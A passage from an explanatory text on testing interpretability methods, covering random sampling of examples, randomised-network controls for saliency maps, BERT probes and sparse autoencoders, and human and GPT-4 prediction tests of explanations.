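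The write-up should give the number of examples drawn, the number that failed, and some of the failures. Readers learn far more from "We drew 50 features at random, and 31 met our standard" than from a page of successes. Authors can still put their best example at the top of the paper, as long as they label it as their best.

If the authors have not done this, a reader sometimes can. The website for *Towards Monosemanticity* lets visitors sort the features randomly, and the appendix to *Feature Visualization* covers every channel. When the outputs are not public, a reviewer can ask how many the authors inspected and request a few more, chosen by a rule like the last-digit rule suggested for heatmaps.

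### How many cases to look at

Suppose that a researcher draws $n$ cases at random and all of them succeed. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For ten cases this gives about 26%. A method that fails on a quarter of all cases could thus quite easily produce ten successes in a row. Except for very small samples, $3/n$ is a good approximation. The bounds are higher if even one case fails:

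| Cases drawn at random | Highest plausible failure rate with no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

These figures apply only to random, independent draws. Ten successes that the authors picked put no useful limit on the failure rate, as the calculation with four heatmaps showed. The cases also have to match the claim. A researcher who checks 300 sentences for one neuron learns a lot about that neuron but almost nothing about the others. Similarly, Jermyn's 412 intervals do not count as 412 separate cases, because they came from only 162 features and neurons.

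Small samples are much better for detecting that a method fails often than for showing that it is reliable. A method that fails half the time has only about a one in a thousand chance of succeeding on all of ten random cases, so ten cases are usually enough to detect the problem. To claim that a method fails less than 1% of the time, authors need about 300 cases with no failures.

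## Check whether an untrained model gives the same picture

A fair sample shows how often a method's outputs look right, but they can look right even when the network has learned nothing. Researchers can check for this with a randomised control, in which they run the same explanation method on a network of the same design with random weights. That network can't recognise dogs, so if the method still produces a convincing "dog detector" from it, a similar picture from the trained network is no evidence that training created one.

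Someone still has to decide whether the two results are alike, and judging by eye brings back the problem of plausibility. It is better to give each result a score, such as a probe's accuracy or the average rating from people who don't know which network they are looking at. Researchers can then compare the trained network's score with the scores of many random networks. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend a standard formula for this:

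$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random runs scoring at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of random runs}}.$$

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would have a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest in a group of 100 networks, one trained and 99 random. The formula adds one to both numbers because the trained network is one of the 100. If four of the 99 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, $p = 5/100 = 0.05$. If none does, $p = 1/100$, so 99 runs can never give a p-value below 0.01, however high the trained network scores.

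A low p-value doesn't mean the difference is large. If a probe is right 61% of the time on the trained network and 60% on each of 99 random ones, then $p = 0.01$, although nearly everything the probe found was there without training. Authors should therefore report both scores as well as the p-value.

### Heatmaps from scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran the best-known version of this control. They tested seven ways of making a heatmap:

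| Method | How it makes the heatmap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the class score | Passed |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image | Changed substantially |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, then multiplies by how far each pixel is from blank | Mixed |
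| GradCAM | Combines the channels of a late layer, weighted by their effect on the class score | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient, but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map | Failed |

Their main network was Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs. They also used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothes. They randomised Inception's weights in 17 stages, from the output back towards the input, and made new heatmaps after each stage. In a separate experiment, they randomised one layer at a time, left the others alone, and got similar results.

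The Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed almost the same even when no trained weights were left. These methods therefore could not help anyone debug the network, because they gave nearly the same picture whether or not it was trained.

The results are mixed because they depend on whether the heatmap shows signs. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input give each pixel a strength and a sign, which shows whether the pixel counts for or against a class. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs almost at once, and the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation. The outline remains because these methods multiply by the image. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0,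 so the map is 0 there whatever the gradient is, and the digit would show up even if the gradients were random numbers.

In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for the network's answer. The digit also remained clearly visible with Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for genuine explanations. Their example is a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its heatmaps look the same as those from a network trained on the correct diagnoses, the heatmaps can't explain how the scans relate to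 the correct diagnoses.

They also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a classic image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It involves no neural network and no training, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. A very simple network shows why edges appear so easily. It slides one 3 × 3 filter with weights $w_{mn}$ over an image, replaces negative results with zero, and adds up the rest. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 where it isn't. The gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is then

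$$\sum_{m,n} w_{mn}\,a_{i+m,\,j+n},$$

where $m$ and $n$ each take the values $-1$, 0 and 1.

In a uniform part of the image, the nine values of $a$ are all 1 or all 0, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. Near an edge, some are 1 and others are 0, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up. This happens with almost any weights, including random ones.

Morcos and Leavitt add that people naturally notice edges. A map that traces edges will usually match what a viewer expects, whether or not it reflects anything about the model. They also list many uses of saliency methods in medical imaging, where a misleading map could do harm.

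### Objections to the heatmap test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a faithful method can fail this test because of the images chosen. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even a random network may respond to it. If so, the correct heatmap for both the trained and the random network would highlight the digit, and the method would appear to fail.

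They therefore designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, they combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. On tasks like this, Guided Backpropagation passed as easily as the plain gradient.

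The evidence for this is itself a set of example heatmaps, with no similarity scores, so it can't show how often Guided Backpropagation gets such images right. The examples do refute the claim that the method's maps never depend on the model, but the problem remains for ordinary photographs, where a map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures similarity. One of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used, the structural similarity index (SSIM), includes the factor

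$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, $\sigma_{AB}$ is 0 and the factor is close to 0, which counts as a large change and therefore as a pass. A method that returned pure noise would get an almost perfect result. Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their good performance may have come from the noise.

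Binder and colleagues also note that randomising from the output backwards leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, later layers can't either, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. When the researchers randomised one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated strongly with the original scores, so its explanations shouldn't have changed much either.

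This objection doesn't apply to the final stage, when all the weights are random. Yona and Greenfeld's argument is more useful there, because even a completely random network may respond more to an object than to a plain background.

In a different test, Binder and colleagues replaced the most highlighted parts of an image with a blurred copy and measured how much the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, whereas the randomisation test had ranked them the other way round. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that most of these researchers had helped to invent, also clearly beat the plain gradient. The blurring test is imperfect too, because a partly blurred photograph is unlike the images the network was trained on. But the conflicting rankings are a good reason not to rank heatmap methods by the randomisation test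 alone.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two new versions of the test to deal with some of these faults. One averages the heatmaps over many slightly altered copies of the input, which reduces the noise before the comparison. The other uses entropy to measure how disordered a map is, instead of comparing two maps pixel by pixel, and checks whether the disorder increases when all the weights become random. A method that produces pure noise should get no credit under this version, because its maps are as disordered before the weights become random as after.

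### A dead salmon and an untrained language model

Méloux and colleagues take their title from a brain-imaging experiment. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and reportedly asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal was significantly related to the task.

The salmon study demonstrated a statistical mistake. A scan divides the brain into thousands of tiny blocks, and researchers test each one separately. If 50,000 blocks contain only noise and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test, about 50 will pass. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each block when they test more blocks.

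In a comparable demonstration, Méloux and colleagues gave BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged its activations over each sentence and checked whether the averages reflected positive or negative sentiment. Several of the main patterns of variation in the activations had a statistically significant correlation with sentiment. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, even though the model had never been trained on language.

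The comparison with the salmon is imperfect. No information from the photographs reached the salmon's brain, so correcting the statistics makes the finding disappear. A random BERT does receive the text. It scrambles the words in the same way every time, so a review containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "superb", and a probe can learn the difference. Some of the correlations may be luck, but the probe was probably detecting real information about the reviews. It would still be a mistake to conclude that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. A correction for multiple tests wouldn't catch this mistake, but a comparison with random networks would. Méloux and colleagues also see a deeper difference, in that several incompatible explanations can often fit the same network equally well.

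They then applied their formula to three probing experiments, with 20 random networks in each. When the probes predicted sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks. When they predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers differed significantly. In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations their names produced in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The researchers kept the model's embeddings, the learned vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone contained some geographic information, and by the final layers the trained model clearly outperformed the randomised ones.

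Twenty random networks are too few for firm conclusions, because the lowest possible p-value is $1/21$ (about 0.048), and a single random network that matches the trained one raises it to $2/21$ (about 0.095). The sentiment result could therefore be due to one or two random networks doing well by chance in each layer. It doesn't show that training made no difference, and the trained network's advantage tended to grow in the later layers.

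The positive results are uncertain too, because the researchers tested all 12 of BERT's layers. A strict correction for multiple tests, of the kind the salmon study called for, would lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to $0.05/12$, or about 0.004. Reaching that threshold would take at least 239 random networks.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random models

Researchers can apply the same control to SAE features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion weights. It compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before training. The other two replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size, and one of these kept the trained embeddings.

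They used a language model to score 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. The language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model meaningless input by giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The resulting features scored close to chance. The test can therefore distinguish structure from noise, but it can't show whether the structure came from training.

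Much of the structure is probably already in the text. Suppose that an input vector $x$ is a combination of a few active features, so that $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of numbers that are mostly zero and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions are different, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an SAE can still find them. This equation leaves out the nonlinear steps in real layers. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks could preserve this kind of structure and perhaps strengthen it, but they don't claim to know which effect explains their main result.

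A different measurement did separate the models. For each feature, the researchers calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy again. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models, it tended to stay low, because many features responded to only one or a few tokens. (High entropy is not a sign of meaning in itself, since the models with meaningless input also had it.)

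So the descriptions of the random models' features, such as "responds to the word Tuesday", may be accurate. But a high score for such a description is not evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned.

The result also varies with the model. In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found that automatic scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. In another earlier study, SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in models trained on chess games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess may differ because its useful concepts line up less neatly with rare events in the input than many word meanings do. They say that SAEs may still find more in trained models than in random ones, and that they are criticizing the average scores.

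### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can also keep the trained language model and randomise part of the explanation method. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction and adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the model's activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes three restricted SAEs. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In the second, they could move only slightly from their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training changed only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

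According to the abstract, these versions match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability score is again based on descriptions written and tested by a language model. The probing score measures how well a single feature predicts something like a text's topic or sentiment. In the editing test, researchers replace feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". They want the model to say that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French.

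The figures in the abstract come from whichever restricted version did best on each measure. The full results for one type of SAE, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, are less even:

| Version | Variation in activations explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
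| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matches the trained SAE on everything. The version closest to it in probing does badly in editing, and the one that matches it in editing does worse in probing. With the encoder fixed at random, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

The scales also make the gaps look smaller than they are. Guessing would score 0.5 on the probing test, so the trained SAE is only 0.22 above chance. The editing score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would fail the first part and pass the second, for a score of about 0.5. One restricted SAE for the language model Llama 3 8B explained none of the variation and did no better than chance on the probing test, but it still scored 0.49 for editing, compared with 0.53 for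 the fully trained SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds for two layers of Gemma and one of Llama. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. "Match" is therefore too strong a word for the overall results, although many of the differences were small.

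The version with the best editing score is also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction at this limit can be written as $0.8r + 0.6u$, where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training can change $u$, so the result can have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction, while two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder could also learn. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, but at that limit $u$ still has a weight of about 0.3.

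To test whether SAE features are meaningful in groups even if single features are not, Korznikov and colleagues probed with five features at once. The trained SAEs beat the best restricted versions by 3% to 8%. They consider this advantage marginal, and point out that researchers usually label and manipulate features one at a time, so a defence based on groups would undermine much of what people do with SAEs.

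Their most direct evidence comes from artificial activations, which they generated from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real models. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

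This shows that an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them. It doesn't show that SAEs miss over 90% of the features in a real language model, because about a third of the artificial features were active in fewer than one sample in 10,000, and the features were independent of each other, which is unlikely in a real model. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type of SAE found only three of the 3,200. But TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its restricted versions again came close to the fully trained one.

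### What a failure rules out, and what a pass leaves open

What a failed control rules out depends on what the researchers randomised:

| What is random | What stays the same | What a similar result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All the model's weights | The design of the network and the inputs | The result doesn't depend on training |
| The layers above the embeddings | The trained embeddings | The later layers add little to the result |
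| The labels of the training data | The images and the training procedure | The result doesn't depend on learning the right answers |
| Part of the SAE | The trained language model | The score doesn't depend on learning that part of the SAE |

An explanation that fails this check may still be true, because a random network may really respond to the digit in a picture or to the word "Tuesday". But the failure undermines a claim about what training produced, which is usually the kind of claim a paper makes. Adebayo and colleagues add that a method which ignores the weights might still reveal something about the network's design, but people should use it only when the design is all they need to know about.

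The control often takes little compute. Making a heatmap for a random network takes no longer than making one for a trained network, and authors can print the two side by side. Training an SAE on a random model takes about as much compute as training the original SAE, so 99 repetitions are unrealistic for a large one. A few runs are still far better than none, if authors report the size of the gap and don't rely on a p-value. Korznikov and colleagues similarly recommend using several seeds where possible and reading the gap on each measure separately, without reducing the results to a single pass or fail.

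Passing the test is weak evidence because it shows only that the output depends on what the researchers randomised. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the heatmap test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet, but a useless method can meet it too. For example, a program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator that scatters bright dots over the image. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different heatmap, so the program would pass, although the dots would have nothing to do with how the network classifies the image.

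## Test whether the explanation helps anyone predict the model

That program would fail a prediction test, because nobody could use its dots to predict what the network will do with another photograph. Researchers can run this test on most explanation methods by showing people some explanations and asking them to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. If the explanations taught them something about the model, they should predict better than people who never saw the explanations.

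Researchers more often judge an explanation by whether they feel they have understood. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) wrote that most explainable AI research relied only on researchers' intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He also argued that the experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation would help a layperson, a situation he called "the inmates running the asylum".

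### What ratings measure

Some proposals have made people's impressions an official criterion. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) lists three properties of a good explanation: generalizability, fidelity and "persuasibility". Generalizability is how well the knowledge in the explanation applies to new cases, and fidelity is the paper's word for faithfulness. Persuasibility is how useful people find the explanation, judged by their satisfaction or how easily they understand it. Yang and colleagues suggest measuring it by comparing heatmaps with boxes that people have drawn around the object, or by studying users' satisfaction, trust and performance.

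Satisfaction ratings matter because people can't use an explanation that confuses them, but these ratings measure only how plausible an explanation seems. Yang and colleagues cite research in which people's satisfaction depended largely on how long they took to respond and had no clear relation to their accuracy. They also warn that researchers who pursue satisfaction too far may produce explanations that persuade users without interpreting the system. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had already proposed separating descriptive explanations from persuasive ones, out of concern that tuning explanations to people's preferences would build their biases into the explanations.

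### Predicting a model from heatmaps

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, directly tested how well people could predict a model's behavior. The model answered questions about photographs, such as "What room is this?" They hired 280 online workers, who predicted either whether the model would answer correctly or what it would answer. Each worker saw 100 photographs with the same question, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. During practice, some workers learned how the model had actually done.

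| | Right or wrong? | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common outcome for the task or question | 58% | 31% |
| Workers without feedback | 63% | 21% |
| Workers with feedback | 76% | 51% |

Some workers also saw an explanation: a heatmap of the model's attention, a GradCAM heatmap, or a bar chart of its confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden. None of these made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback.

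The gain from feedback makes this result more informative because it shows that the model had habits people could learn, such as answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. Workers learned these habits from fifty practice photographs, and the explanations did not add to what they learned. The study could still have missed a small benefit, because it divided its 280 workers among many conditions.

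The heatmaps may also have contained information that people couldn't use. A small neural network that predicted the model's mistakes from the question and the GradCAM heatmap was right 73% of the time, compared with 65% for one that used the question and the photograph. Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't compare these figures with the human results. They say they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations when they tried the tasks themselves.

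*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that heatmaps slightly improved people's predictions of an image classifier's output. In the study, 64 people with technical backgrounds predicted whether the classifier would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar photographs with the classifier's output for each. Half of the participants also saw LRP heatmaps of those 12 examples. This half predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the other half and 50% for guessing. The difference is only just significant ($p = 0.045$) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction out of 14.

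The choice of photographs also matters when judging these scores. The classifier detected the animal in ten of the 14, correctly in six and mistakenly in four. Someone who answered "yes" every time would therefore have scored 71%, although participants had no way of knowing that. Across all groups, they were right about 79% of the correct detections, but only 47% of the false ones and 37% of the photographs in which the classifier missed an animal. They mostly expected it to be right, so they did worst on the cases where a warning would have been most useful. (Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare kinds of error.)

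The heatmaps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. When participants listed what they thought the classifier responded to, 84% of the features named by the heatmap group were things a heatmap can mark, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% for the other participants. A heatmap can't mark the brightness or contrast of a whole photograph, so it may distract people from such properties even when they affect the result.

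### Choosing between four explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared four methods in 19 studies with 50 people each. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of a photograph to small patches of training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges the matches in a decision tree.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. When they saw GradCAM heatmaps for a bird species classifier, they believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the incorrect ones. An author who asked people only about correct predictions would have concluded that the heatmaps were convincing and helpful.

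The main task was harder to pass by being agreeable. Participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation but without the name of the class, and had to pick the correct one. They managed this about 40% of the time overall, where guessing would give 25%. The average covers very different results, as the bird studies show:

| Method | Correct choices when the classifier was right | Correct choices when it was wrong |
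|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 71% | 26% |
| BagNet | 46% | 32% |
| ProtoPNet | 55% | Not reported |
| ProtoTree | 34% | Not reported |

GradCAM did best when the classifier was right, but it did no better than guessing when the classifier was wrong, which is when someone using explanations to catch mistakes needs them most.

Picking the correct class is a different task from predicting the model, so Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four classes the classifier had chosen. With BagNet, participants answered correctly 50% of the time when the classifier was right and 30% when it was wrong. This is surprising because BagNet adds up the values in each class's heatmap and chooses the class with the highest total. The heatmaps are faithful, but people could not see which total was highest. A poor result in a prediction test may therefore mean that an explanation is hard to read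 rather than wrong.

Participants valued the explanations more than their results justified. On average, they rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good", and the ratings fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.5, after they saw their scores. They still said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6 percentage points more accurate, or 11 points in high-risk uses.

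Kim and colleagues' studies suggest that testing explanations with people can be affordable. The main GradCAM task cost $70 for 50 participants. Designing a study and building its interface takes much more effort, but Kim and colleagues released their software so that others could reuse it.

### Predicting a neuron from pictures

To test an explanation of a neuron, people predict the neuron's activation instead of the model's output. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs and asked which one strongly activated a particular channel in GoogLeNet. As a guide, participants saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. The reference images were either feature visualisations or real photographs.

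In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualisations. Without reference images, people did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the visualisations do carry information about what a channel responds to. But with real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, people chose correctly 92% of the time and answered faster and more confidently. The gap was larger in a second experiment with 23 participants, who scored 91% with photographs and 72% with visualisations. Experts in neural networks did no better than other people.

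Real photographs have an advantage in this task because participants can match one photograph to another. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right task because people usually want to know how a network treats real inputs. That is reasonable for anyone who wants to understand ordinary behaviour, but less convincing for an auditor looking for inputs that don't appear in any dataset.

They also checked whether the channels *Feature Visualization* had identified as clearest were easier to predict than randomly chosen ones. Scores were slightly higher for the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant. This is some evidence that hand-picking did little harm in that case, though a test with ten people would not reveal a modest difference. The photographs also came from the extreme ends of each channel's range, where almost any channel may look clear.

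Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task on a much larger scale. They tested 767 randomly chosen units from nine image networks, using more than 1,900 online workers. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and two had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. People scored around 80% with real photographs for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and real photographs again helped more than feature visualisations.

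The 80% score depended on using extreme photographs. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same reference images but took test photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with real reference photographs and fell almost to chance with feature visualisations. Even at the 99th percentile, only 10,000 photographs in a collection of a million would activate the unit more strongly. A figure with nine top-activating examples shows only the first nine of those 10,000, and people who had studied such examples could not reliably apply what they had learned to the rest.

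The harder test would be unfair if the unit responds to one thing at the top of its range and another lower down. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the activations, which would suggest this, but found a single smooth distribution. That makes a mixed response less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two kinds of image can easily overlap in how strongly they activate a unit.

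### Language models as the test subjects

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, the 307,200 neurons that OpenAI described in 2023 would have cost over a million dollars. OpenAI therefore gave the job to GPT-4, which took the place of both the researcher and the test subject:

1. GPT-4 received some texts that activated a neuron, with the activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to.
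2. GPT-4 then received the description and a text without activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token.
3. A program compared the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two. If $s_t$ is the predicted activation on token $t$, $a_t$ is the real one, and $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are their averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}.$$

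A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means no linear relationship. A description can fail this test, and most did. But the result depends heavily on which texts the program uses. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, the program used ten texts for each neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

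An invented neuron shows what can go wrong. Suppose it responds strongly to "Wednesday" and more weakly to other words for the middle of something, and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "days of the week". To keep the arithmetic short, each text counts as a single prediction:

| Texts | Predicted activation | Real activation |
|---|---|---|
| **Set A: top and random texts** | | |
| Five top texts, all with "Wednesday" | 10 each | 10, 9, 9, 8, 8 |
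| Five random texts, with no day | 0 each | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| **Set B: texts that test the description** | | |
| One with "Wednesday" | 10 | 9 |
| Six with the other days | 10 each | 0 each |
| Three with "midweek", "halfway" and "midpoint" | 0 each | 4, 3, 3 |

The description scores 0.99 on set A but −0.33 on set B, where its predictions are worse than useless. Random texts seldom reveal the problem because they seldom mention any particular word. If one text in 200 names a day other than Wednesday, the chance that at least one of five random texts does so is $1 - 0.995^5$, or about 2.5%.

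*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* makes the same argument with years instead of days, then tests real descriptions in a way that would expose the mistake. The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description, put these into sentences, and checked whether they activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the description.

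On average, 64% of the examples that fitted a description activated the neuron, and 50% of the examples that activated the neuron fitted the description. The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall. The names were reversed for unit 143 because the neuron was treated there as a detector of dogs, whereas here the description is treated as a predictor of the neuron. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

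These were among the best-scoring 0.6% of all the descriptions. They carried information about their neurons, since descriptions paired with the wrong neurons matched almost nothing. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero. But within this group, a higher original score did not predict a better result on the new test, so a description that scored 0.95 was no more likely to do well than one that scored 0.8.

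OpenAI had partly remedied this by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them, which raised scores. For the invented neuron, "Thursday" would be an obvious counterexample to try.

### Scores for sparse autoencoder features

Researchers have since applied the same idea to SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recommends writing descriptions that fit a broader range of the texts that activate a feature. Some newer scores, including the one that Heap and colleagues used, replace the token-by-token predictions with easier yes-or-no questions.

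The choice of wrong answers matters as much in these tests as the choice of texts did in OpenAI's. If all the wrong answers come from unrelated passages, the description "days of the week" will score well even for a feature that responds only to "Wednesday". Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test is a useful complement, because some of its newly written texts would probably mention other days. But it doesn't use a description, so it can't replace tests that do.

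A good score is also weak evidence if features from a random model score just as well, as Heap and colleagues found for some features. A convincing evaluation of descriptions would combine several checks, because each catches a fault that the others can miss. It would use texts from the whole activation range, include near misses such as "Thursday", check new examples that fit the description, and report the score for a random model.

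### Whether prediction tests favour simple explanations

Test subjects who have only a few minutes with an explanation can use it only if it is simple. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey of the field, cites Herman's warning that human evaluations favour simpler descriptions. Researchers who choose methods by such tests may reject an accurate account of a complicated mechanism and keep a crude rule that works on most inputs.

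A full ProtoTree explanation comes from a tree with 511 decision points and takes up to ten steps, which overwhelmed people in Kim and colleagues' pilot studies. To be fair to the method, the researchers showed participants most of the steps already completed and left them only the last two. They therefore didn't test the explanation in its original form, and we can't tell from the low score of 34% whether an expert with an afternoon to study the whole tree would have done better.

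Besides being complex, ProtoTree's explanations depend on claims that one part of a bird resembles another, and people's ratings of that resemblance had almost no correlation with the model's (0.06). When participants followed an ordinary decision tree, they got 86.5% of the questions right. They understood the form of ProtoTree's explanations, but could not apply the resemblance claims to a new bird because their sense of similarity differed from the model's.

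The objection also applies more strongly to ratings than to predictions. People may prefer a simple explanation that is false, but they can't use it to predict correctly in cases where it gives the wrong answer. *Explaining Explanations* itself says that the most interpretable descriptions often lack predictive power, a fault that a prediction test can detect but a rating can't. Researchers can reduce the remaining bias by giving people more time, including cases where the simple rule and the fuller account disagree, or letting a computer make the predictions, which it could easily have done for BagNet by adding up the heatmaps.

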